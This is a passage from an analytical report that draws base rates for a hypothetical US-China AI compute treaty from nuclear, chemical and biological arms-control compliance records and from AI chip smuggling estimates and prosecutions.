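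Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and the United States joined later that month. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and they have done almost no work in the country since a second round of attacks began on February 28, 2026. On September 9, 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access impossible. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). For now, the absence of new discoveries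 in Iran is very weak evidence about what is happening there.

The findings have a larger gap at the beginning of the record. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) starts its list of cases with Iraq in 1991. There were no findings in the treaty's first two decades, yet Kaplow's data show that several members had weapons programs in the 1970s and 1980s. An analyst in 1990 who treated findings as a count of violations would have estimated a violation rate of zero.

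### Secret sites and declared sites

The number of violations the agency missed depends on the detection probability, the chance that a violation is discovered within a stated time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most useful review. Baker also led the 2025 study on verifying AI agreements. The review uses a dataset that includes seven NPT members that pursued nuclear weapons: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

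Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency detected only one of those seven efforts while it was going on, or about 14%. That was in North Korea, where the first inspections found that the government had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. At declared facilities, by contrast, the agency designs its sampling to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. States that wanted a bomb pursued it at other sites, and Baker knows of no state that has tried to take a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards.

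The six programs all ended or came to light before they had produced a weapon. Intelligence agencies, an exile group, a war and changes of government exposed several of them. The 14% measures only what inspectors found, on their own or with tips from governments, under rules that gave them little power to look beyond declared sites. Iraq, for example, ran part of its program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

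After Iraq, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Baker finds no known major failure in states that have both agreements. But he also says the protocol is almost untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons capability while applying it. (Iran denies seeking weapons.) Inspectors did find traces of undeclared work there, though it is unclear how long after the work took place.

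### Krasnoyarsk and the INF missile

The NPT mostly binds states that have no nuclear weapons. For rivals that already have what a treaty restricts, the main record is the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Much of the argument about that record concerns two disputes.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles. A network of large radars could have been a first step toward a nationwide defense, so the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The evidence of a violation was the radar's position and direction, which satellites could photograph. The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space, which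 the treaty permitted.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank critical of arms control, reports that the Reagan administration formally declared the radar a violation in 1985. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, six years after the radar was discovered. Dodge attributes the admission to political change in Moscow and gives American pressure little credit. The Soviet Union agreed to tear the radar down, and the treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002.

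The second dispute, over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, ended differently. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, the US State Department accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned cruise missile. The United States waited two more years before calling a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes. The State Department repeated the accusation every year through 2018, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

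Russia never admitted a violation. It said the missile's range was below the limit and accused the United States of breaches of its own. Here the evidence was harder for outsiders to check, since a missile's range isn't visible in a photograph and much of the American case depended on classified monitoring of test flights. The example agreement would produce disputes more like this one, because satellite images would not show how much computation went into a model.

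Both disputes took at least five years from the first official concern to any kind of end. An analyst who counted such cases only after they were settled would always have an out-of-date rate, and it would still not include the INF case.

### Rates per treaty, per state and per party

Baker reviews six nuclear arms limitation agreements between Washington and Moscow: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the interim agreement of 1972, the INF Treaty, START, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. If the Krasnoyarsk radar and the INF missile count as the serious violations, two of the six treaties were seriously violated, a rate of 33%. Dodge adds that Russia violated New START before suspending it, which would raise the rate to 50%.

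The rate per state is also 50%, since one of the two parties was a violator. If the analyst treats the Soviet Union and Russia as separate states, the rate rises to 67%, because each is responsible for one of the two cases and so two of the three states are violators. This choice can move the rate by 17 percentage points because there are so few states.

The American analyst in the example has to judge one party, but both figures are rates per treaty, which give the chance that any party violates. Six treaties with two parties each make 12 opportunities for violation, and two violations in 12 is about 17%. The treaties were in force for about 104 years in total, or 208 party-years, so serious violations began at a rate of roughly 1% per party-year, about six times Kaplow's rate for NPT members.

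If the analyst must take a single prior from nuclear history, 17% is easier to defend for China than 5%. Both parties to the example agreement would already be able to do what it restricts, and each would see the other as its main rival. The agreement would also not have a hundred uninvolved members bringing down the average rate of violations. With a prior of 17%, the posterior after the satellite images would be about 67%.

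The estimate from these six treaties is still weak. They involved the same two sides and many of the same officials, so they provide less information than six independent cases would. The United States also made both of the accusations counted as violations here. Baker describes Russia's counter-accusations as relatively minor or tenuous, but a Russian analyst might count some of them as US violations. China was not a party to any of the six treaties.

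### Two readings of the record

Baker and Dodge study overlapping history but form very different impressions of it. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system in each of three fields: safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, and the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. In the foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute, writes that authoritarian governments opposed to the West "typically violate arms control restrictions that become inconvenient".

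The two claims are compatible. Baker asks how often violations escaped detection, while Payne describes how often a certain kind of government commits them. If a state cheated under every treaty it signed and was caught every time, both would be right. Payne's claim informs the prior probability of a violation, and Baker's evidence informs the likelihood ratio, which helps determine how reassuring it is when inspectors find nothing.

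Baker's reference class consists of the strongest verification systems. His paper also covers the failures of weaker ones, but a reader who remembers only the headline would miss them. The strong systems have also faced very few attempted violations. A system with only a 50% chance of catching each violation would still have a one-in-four chance of a perfect record after two attempts. Baker acknowledges that a sufficiently well-kept secret would not appear in any public record, but he thinks there are few such secrets, since states usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid.

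That argument is weaker for AI, because a government that secretly trains a powerful model for cyber operations or intelligence work may gain most by never revealing it.

Dodge's reference class is treaties with hostile authoritarian governments over the past century, and her evidence from the years between the world wars is substantial. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it at 41,700, 19% more. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was almost 50% heavier than its official 10,000 tons. After the First World War, British and French inspectors could at first go almost anywhere in Germany, but Germany still rearmed in secret. When questions arose about the *Bismarck*, a senior British naval planner replied that the main safeguard was the good faith of the signatories. Dodge concludes that the treaties failed for lack of will, which better inspections would not have fixed.

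These cases show that such governments can cheat on a large scale, but showing that they typically do requires counting the restrictions they kept as well as the ones they broke. Baker reports that, apart from the INF case, the United States mostly confirmed Soviet and Russian compliance under the three treaties that had extensive inspections. Neither side is widely thought to have attempted the worst possible violation, which would have been to keep far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed.

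The phrase "that become inconvenient" also makes the claim hard to test. If an analyst judges a restriction inconvenient only after a state has broken it, the claim is true by definition. To test it, someone would have to list the inconvenient restrictions in advance and then count how many were broken.

Payne's class also leaves out violators that were friendly to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan were under American protection when they worked toward nuclear weapons as NPT members in the 1970s. An analyst who assigned a high prior probability of violation only to hostile governments would have missed both.

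### A clean record that may not be clean

Nuclear test bans seem to have the best compliance record. Baker finds "no clear, prominent case" of a state violating one. His main possible exception is the Vela incident of 1979, when there were mixed signs of a nuclear weapon test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because several required states have not ratified it, but Baker notes that observers generally believe its signatories have respected it. Its network of about 300 sensor stations is already working and detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Those detections are good evidence that the sensors work, but not that states comply, since North Korea never signed the treaty and announced the tests itself.

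On February 6, 2026, three years after Baker's review, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had tried to hide them. According to Cohen and Atwood, in *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test*, the accusation centers on an event in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's test site. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw gave its seismic magnitude as 2.75 and said that the signal was consistent with a single explosion but not with an earthquake or mining blasts.

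Other experts argued that the seismic data alone could not establish that the explosion was nuclear. US officials told Cohen and Atwood that intelligence collected afterward was a key part of the case. They have not published this intelligence, and secret intelligence has been badly wrong before, as on Iraq in 2002. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", said China was keeping to its testing moratorium, and suggested the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. The United States had also said in 2019 that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests, which Russia denied.

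Nobody outside a few governments can say whether China has violated the test ban. An analyst can count the case as a fraction, so someone who thinks it 60% likely that China tested would add 0.6 to the count of violations. This is more honest than entering zero on the grounds that no court has ruled, or one on the grounds that Washington is confident. It also makes the disagreement visible, since a Chinese analyst might enter 0.05.

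China has signed the test ban but not ratified it, and no treaty in force forbids it to test underground. DiNanno spoke of "test ban commitments". A strict count of treaty violations would therefore leave the event out even if it was a nuclear explosion, but an analyst interested in whether Beijing keeps its promises would include it. The example agreement would raise the same legal complication in its early years.

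The accusation is probably the closest nuclear parallel to the case in the example. It involves the same two governments, an ambiguous physical sign and intelligence that the accuser will not release. The public accusation came more than five years after the event. If accusations under an AI agreement took as long, its record could look perfect for five years while at least one party was breaking it.

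### A rate that responds to its own history

Even an accurate count of violations would not give a constant rate, because violations encourage further violations, as Kaplow found. His method shows how large this effect might be and when to expect it.

Kaplow takes every NPT member in every year from 1968 to 2010, except the five permitted nuclear powers, and records whether it had a weapons program. He measures the treaty's track record as the number of violators in that year minus the number three years earlier. In his simplest model, this measure has a coefficient of 0.697 on the log odds of having a program, so an increase of one violator multiplies the odds by e^0.697, or about 2. A member with a 1% chance of having a program would go to about 2%, and with an increase of three violators to about 8%. The estimate changes little when he adds controls for wealth, nuclear assistance, rivals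 and alliances.

His explanation is that each state will comply only if it expects enough others to, and that the treaty's record shapes that expectation. The 1990s fit this account. South Africa joined the treaty after dismantling its bombs, Argentina and Brazil ended their programs, and no new state began one during the decade.

This mechanism depends on verification, since a record without detected violations is weak evidence of compliance when nobody is checking. Kaplow finds that the track record has no significant effect when few members are under meaningful inspection, but that the effect appears once about a quarter of them are.

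The doubling warrants caution. It rests on nine violators, even though the data cover thousands of member-years. Several programs also shared a cause, such as a common supplier or the end of the Cold War, so they could have risen and fallen together without any government reacting to the others. Kaplow's definition of the trend also seems to include the state whose behavior he is explaining. If so, a state that starts a program raises the count of violators by one, which would create some association automatically.

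The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it implies that an American analyst's prior for China should depend partly on how American compliance looks from Beijing, which a fixed base rate would ignore. If Chinese intelligence suspected an undeclared training run at an American laboratory, a Chinese violation would be more likely, even if satellite images showed no change. Better monitoring would make a clean record more reassuring to the other side, but it would also make a discovered violation more likely to prompt another.

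### Where the nuclear record stops helping

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules on very large training runs about as well as they verified nuclear treaties. He means runs that need thousands of specialized chips with tamper-evident logs of their activity. His argument depends on preparations, above all ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on a modest early system that governments could strengthen later. Because the argument is about how hard verification would be, it gives no reason to expect the same violation rates, and three features of the nuclear record make those rates a poor fit for AI agreements.

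Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and have few civilian uses. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The scarcity of this material prevented most NPT members from violating the treaty, whatever their governments wanted, which helps explain why the violation rate per member is so low. The United States and China, by contrast, already have large numbers of AI chips in ordinary commercial use, so either could carry out a prohibited training run with equipment it already owns.

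Inspectors would also learn less from accounting for chips than from accounting for uranium. Material diverted to a weapon is missing from the reactor or store where it belongs, and inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains. A chip used for three months on a prohibited run is still in its rack afterward. The states that wanted nuclear weapons avoided declared facilities, but a state that wanted to break the example agreement might find it most convenient to use a declared data center.

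The second difference is that nuclear and missile activity leaves more distinctive physical evidence than AI training does. Inspectors in Iran found uranium particles at places where the work had apparently ended years before. A nuclear test shakes the ground, proving a missile's range requires a flight, and inspectors under the START treaties did much of their work by counting and measuring. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a permitted one, and neither leaves a residue in the building that would identify it later. Much of the nuclear record came from discoveries made long after the fact, and similar discoveries about AI would depend on logs, documents and people willing to talk.

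The third difference is that the nuclear record took decades to build. The IAEA began comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, made its first finding of noncompliance about twenty years later, and only then gained the power to search widely for secret sites. The counts by Carlson, Findlay and Kaplow draw on inspections, defections, wars and confessions spread over four decades. A compliance judgment about an AI agreement in its second or third year has to be compared with the NPT in 1972 or 1973, when inspectors had not reported any country but several governments were already working toward nuclear weapons.

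## Chemical and biological weapons treaties as a source of priors

A factory that makes pesticides uses much the same equipment as one that makes nerve agents, and a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines could also grow anthrax. Governments that ban chemical and biological weapons therefore have to find a small amount of forbidden work inside large, useful industries. An AI agreement would pose a similar problem, so analysts who find the nuclear record a poor fit often turn to these treaties.

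The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. They must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they own, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and had 186 members at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), but it has no inspectors.

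### What Syria declared and what it kept

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, while the United States was threatening to strike. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons, and that the last of this stock left the country in June 2014. Julian Tangaere, who led the OPCW's mission there, said the convention is "all based on trust". His inspectors could confirm the removal only of weapons that Syria had declared.

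The OPCW's staff doubted the declaration almost from the start. Since 2014 they have listed 26 problems with it and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In July 2020, almost seven years after Syria joined the convention, the organization's Executive Council made a formal finding against it and gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of its rights.

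Finding the hidden weapons took nearly thirteen years and a change of government. Assad fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate at the Security Council objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. In June, Syria added to its declaration a production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, a UN official told the Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August, its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the new director-general said in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era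 Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons program is still unknown. Assad's government declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information pointing to more than 100 others. Syria's ambassador to the organization told Flatoff that he does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

The unresolved discrepancies were much better evidence for analysts than the destruction of everything on the list. But discrepancies can also mislead. In August 2025, Assad's former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and inspectors asked the new government to keep them where they were. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) relays the official explanation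 that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Under Assad, almost any analyst would have called this concealment. But the new government had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents that same month, and it opened an investigation, so disorder after a civil war is at least as plausible. If chips were missing from a Chinese inventory, analysts would also have to judge whether the cause was concealment or disorder.

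### Russia and the question of who may accuse

Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons of chemical agents, the world's largest stockpile, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it. Less than six months later, someone in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents that Russia had never declared. OPCW laboratories confirmed which chemical was used but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia within about a week, and The Washington Times (2020) reported that the United States later certified Russia as noncompliant over the attack. Russia denies responsibility.

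Brookes (2020), in *Russian Security Agreement Violations Raise Concerns About Future Pacts with Moscow*, concludes that Russia must have an active undeclared weapons program, perhaps with production plants and stockpiles. The program's existence follows if Russia carried out the attack. The plants and stockpiles are less certain, because an assassin needs very little nerve agent and a single laboratory could make it.

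Several newer accusations show the same division of labor. In February 2026, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) calls poisoning "highly likely" to have caused his death. Russia rejected the accusation and argued that the convention does not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The OPCW's director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, but he left the case itself to the member states.

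In Ukraine, three OPCW missions found CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Arias told the Council that both sides were making a growing number of allegations and that his staff had no mandate to identify the users. The United States (2025), however, accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in "clear violations of the Convention". The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites Dutch and German intelligence findings that Russia is escalating its chemical attacks, as well as Ukrainian reports of more than 10,000 breaches. The United States has also determined that Sudan used chemical weapons in its civil war. On that case, Arias said the OPCW "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

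Syria is the exception, because in 2018 OPCW members gave the organisation a mandate to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks there. But the work is slow. In January 2026, its investigators concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

### The rate under each count

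The OPCW has formally found one state, Syria, to be noncompliant. The United States has found at least five noncompliant, including Iran and Myanmar, which it cited chiefly for incomplete declarations of past activity. The last column of the table shows each rate after updating on the satellite images, as before.

| Source of the findings | States counted | Denominator | Rate | Posterior after the images |
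|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Syria | 193 members | 0.5% | about 5% |
| United States | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Sudan, Syria | 193 members | 2.6% | about 21% |
| United States | Russia, Syria | 8 members that declared stockpiles | 25% | about 77% |

The OPCW's 0.5% partly reflects the limits of its powers, because it can name perpetrators in only one country. The American count has fewer gaps of this kind, but it comes from one government, which has never listed itself. The United States finished destroying its own stockpile in 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. An analyst in Moscow who counted missed deadlines would include the United States and, to be consistent, Russia.

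The eight members that declared stockpiles are probably the best reference class for judging the United States or China, since both would join an AI agreement already owning what it restricts. Libya arguably belongs among the violators in this class too, because after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared mustard-gas shells that he had hidden from inspectors. Counting Libya as a violator raises the violation rate to 38% and the posterior to about 86%.

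These figures may be too high for China. Syria joined to avoid an attack, and Libya disarmed under heavy sanctions and pressure, whereas Beijing and Washington would presumably sign because each wanted the other's promise. The similar figure of 17% from the six nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow is only weak support for the 25%, because Moscow is a violator in both samples.

In both Syria and Libya, hidden weapons turned up after the government that hid them had collapsed. An analyst can't count on a similar collapse in China or the United States, so violations there could stay undiscovered for much longer.

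### Challenge inspections

Under the convention, any member can look for what a state leaves off its list by demanding a challenge inspection of any site in that state's territory, declared or not. The accused has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The accuser may send an observer. The host can keep inspectors outside the site for up to four and a half days, but within 12 hours of their arrival in the country it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.

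*Requesting a Challenge Inspection* argues that the United States should have requested one at Barzah, a Syrian research center. The OPCW told Syria on January 19, 2017 that it would inspect Barzah ten days later. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and inspectors did not get in until late February. They did not see every area, and nobody had logged what left the site in the meantime. The inspections found no violation, but American intelligence still considered Barzah part of Syria's weapons program. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France destroyed the center with missiles.

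Members have practiced challenge inspections in mock exercises, but none has ever requested a real one, even though the American findings show that they don't trust each other. One reason is that a search that finds nothing helps the accused. Laura Holgate, a former US official, said of OPCW investigations in Syria that a team that found nothing would give Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". A request also reveals which site the accuser is watching and invites a request in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments do not use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

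Governments prefer milder steps. In the Navalny case, they sent the accused state a formal request for clarification under the same article of the convention, and the Czech Republic (2026) supported them.

When governments don't use a treaty's formal procedure for pursuing violations, the official record undercounts them. Suppose that ten of the convention's 193 members have violated it, and that other governments noticed six of the violations but formally pursued only two (these counts are invented). The official record would show a violation rate of 1%, although the true rate would be 5%. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for the four violations that nobody noticed. They are less useful for the four that governments noticed but chose not to pursue, because that number depends on alliances and on what else was being negotiated at the time.

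States could easily stay silent under the example agreement too. The United States and China would run its secretariat together, and either might raise a discrepancy privately or let it pass during a trade negotiation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would also give later analysts a better record, because the number of inspections would no longer depend on diplomacy.

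### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and ran the largest biological weapons program in history while a member. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

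An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some outside experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 he and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

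The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in January 1984, but it knew little about the program's scale until insiders revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed the program's existence in April 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

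Without an inspectorate, the convention has no routine way to produce a finding. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Only Russia has done so, accusing the United States in 2022 of running military biological work in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an investigation. The rate of formal findings is therefore 0 out of 186. It would also have been zero in 1985, when tens of thousands of people were working on the weapons.

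In its report, the U.S. State Department judges that North Korea and Russia have offensive programs in violation of the treaty. These two countries are 1.1% of members, and using that rate as the prior gives a posterior of about 10% after the images. The department also raises concerns about China and Iran but does not call either a current violator. Counting all four gives a prior of 2.2% and a posterior of about 18%.

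The entry on China is relevant to the example agreement because it is rare evidence of China's own conduct under an arms control treaty, though it depends entirely on American intelligence. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but China has never disclosed having one. China joined the treaty in 1984, so if both dates are right, it was in violation for several years. The report's formal finding is only that the United States lacks the information to say whether China ever eliminated the program.

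### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins made by fungi as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them from the Hmong minority, had said that aircraft released a yellow substance that fell like rain, and that people then became sick and died. A laboratory in Minnesota found the toxins on a leaf and twig from Cambodia. Producing or stockpiling such toxins as weapons would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins as well as microbes.

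The evidence weakened as more people examined it. British and US Army laboratories each tested dozens of samples and could not confirm the toxins. The yellow spots contained large amounts of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help carry the poison into people's lungs, but the pollen came from local plants and its protein was gone, as if something had digested it. Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley proposed that the yellow rain was the droppings of wild honeybees, which fly out in large groups to defecate. They were caught in such a shower on a field trip to Thailand in 1984. When American investigators interviewed witnesses again, they found many of the original accounts unreliable.

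The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some who defend the charge still cite illnesses that bee droppings would not explain. Most scientists who have studied the case consider it a false alarm.

The January 1984 report to Congress accused the Soviet Union of two violations of the same treaty, the secret program and the toxin attacks. The first accusation was correct but late, and the second was probably wrong. A count of states would score the report as a success, because the Soviet Union was a violator, while a count of accusations would score it as one out of two.

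Yellow rain also shows how to withdraw a piece of evidence. Suppose an analyst in 1981 had a prior of 10% for a Soviet violation and gave the yellow rain reports a likelihood ratio of 10, which raised the probability to about 53%. On learning about the bees, the analyst should have changed that ratio to roughly 1 and gone back to 10%. Going below 10% because the accusers had embarrassed themselves would have been a mistake, since the explanation for yellow rain was not evidence about what was happening inside Biopreparat.

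### Sarin, chlorine and computer chips

Chemical analysis can provide extremely strong evidence. Sarin has no civilian use, and a forensic team found traces of it in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. The Czech statement on Navalny similarly says that there is no "plausible benign explanation" for the presence of epibatidine. If the samples are authentic, the likelihood ratio for poisoning could be in the thousands, and an analyst would hardly need a base rate. By contrast, a permitted AI training run and a forbidden one may use the same chips in the same building, so an inspector learns very little by identifying the hardware. The prior therefore matters much more in judging compliance with an AI agreement than in a case where a laboratory has confirmed a nerve agent.

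Chlorine is a better comparison for AI than sarin. Water treatment plants need it, so owning it is legal, and it becomes a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one. It also disperses quickly and leaves little behind. Chlorine accounted for most of the chemical attacks in Syria, and its use has been much harder to prove than sarin's.

How much this difficulty applies to an AI agreement depends on what the agreement prohibits. Under the example agreement, inspectors would have to determine whether a run exceeded the compute threshold and whether the state declared it, but not what the run was for. They would need trustworthy logs, but both questions have definite answers. An agreement that banned training for offensive cyber operations would be closer to the biological convention, where the State Department concedes that it has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted public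 health and biodefense research from forbidden work. Accusations under such an agreement could stay unresolved for decades, as several have under the biological convention.

Challenge inspections would also need changes. Recording the vehicles that leave a site makes sense when the evidence is a truckload of cylinders, but a trained model fits on a small drive or can leave over a network, and an operator can stop a training run in minutes. Even 12 hours' notice could be too long unless the chips kept records that the operator could not alter.

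The analogy is strongest for the ways a state might hide its work. Biopreparat shows that a government can conceal a huge prohibited program inside a legitimate industry, and a Chinese or American cloud company could provide the same cover. A weapons laboratory can also occupy part of an ordinary building, where satellites would not identify it. A very large training run is easier to notice, but a state could make it similarly hard to find by splitting it among several commercial data centers. Analysts would then depend on an insider deciding to talk, as Western governments did with Biopreparat.

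## Chip export controls and company safety pledges as sources of priors

Two compliance records concern AI itself. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and prosecutes people who evade the rules. AI companies have made public safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have scored how well they kept them. An analyst might expect these records to be more relevant to the example agreement than the record of any treaty on uranium or nerve agents.

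But neither record includes a case of one state violating an agreement with another. The chip record shows how much hardware crosses a border in violation of one government's law, and the pledge record shows mostly what companies publish about promises they face no penalty for breaking.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts extrapolate from known cases and from the market inside China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates smuggling by shell companies, which buy small lots from resellers in third countries, and by working cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending part of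 the hardware on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. CNAS calls the listings data patchy and probably unreliable.

The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate for actual chips is 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

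Epoch AI combines two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. The first starts with twelve alleged smuggling operations involving about 157,000 chips, discounts that figure because some allegations may be false, and scales the result up to account for undiscovered operations. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

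The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because both probably count some of the same chips and many of the vendor figures come from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar total of 452,000 H100-equivalents (the unit also used in its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*), but it too started from the CNAS estimate for 2024.

Epoch AI's estimate of total chip smuggling depends most on the share that was detected. It assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% (a footnote gives the upper figure as 60%). The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%. Data on chip smuggling can't establish the detection rate, so even the best estimate depends partly on base rates from other kinds of wrongdoing. Epoch AI drew on detection rates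 for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

### The main prosecutions

The largest case involves Super Micro, a California server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

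The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking copies of servers for auditors to inspect. Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real ones had allegedly left for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Sun and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers before a US government inspection that December. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro said it is not a defendant, and it has cut ties with all three men.

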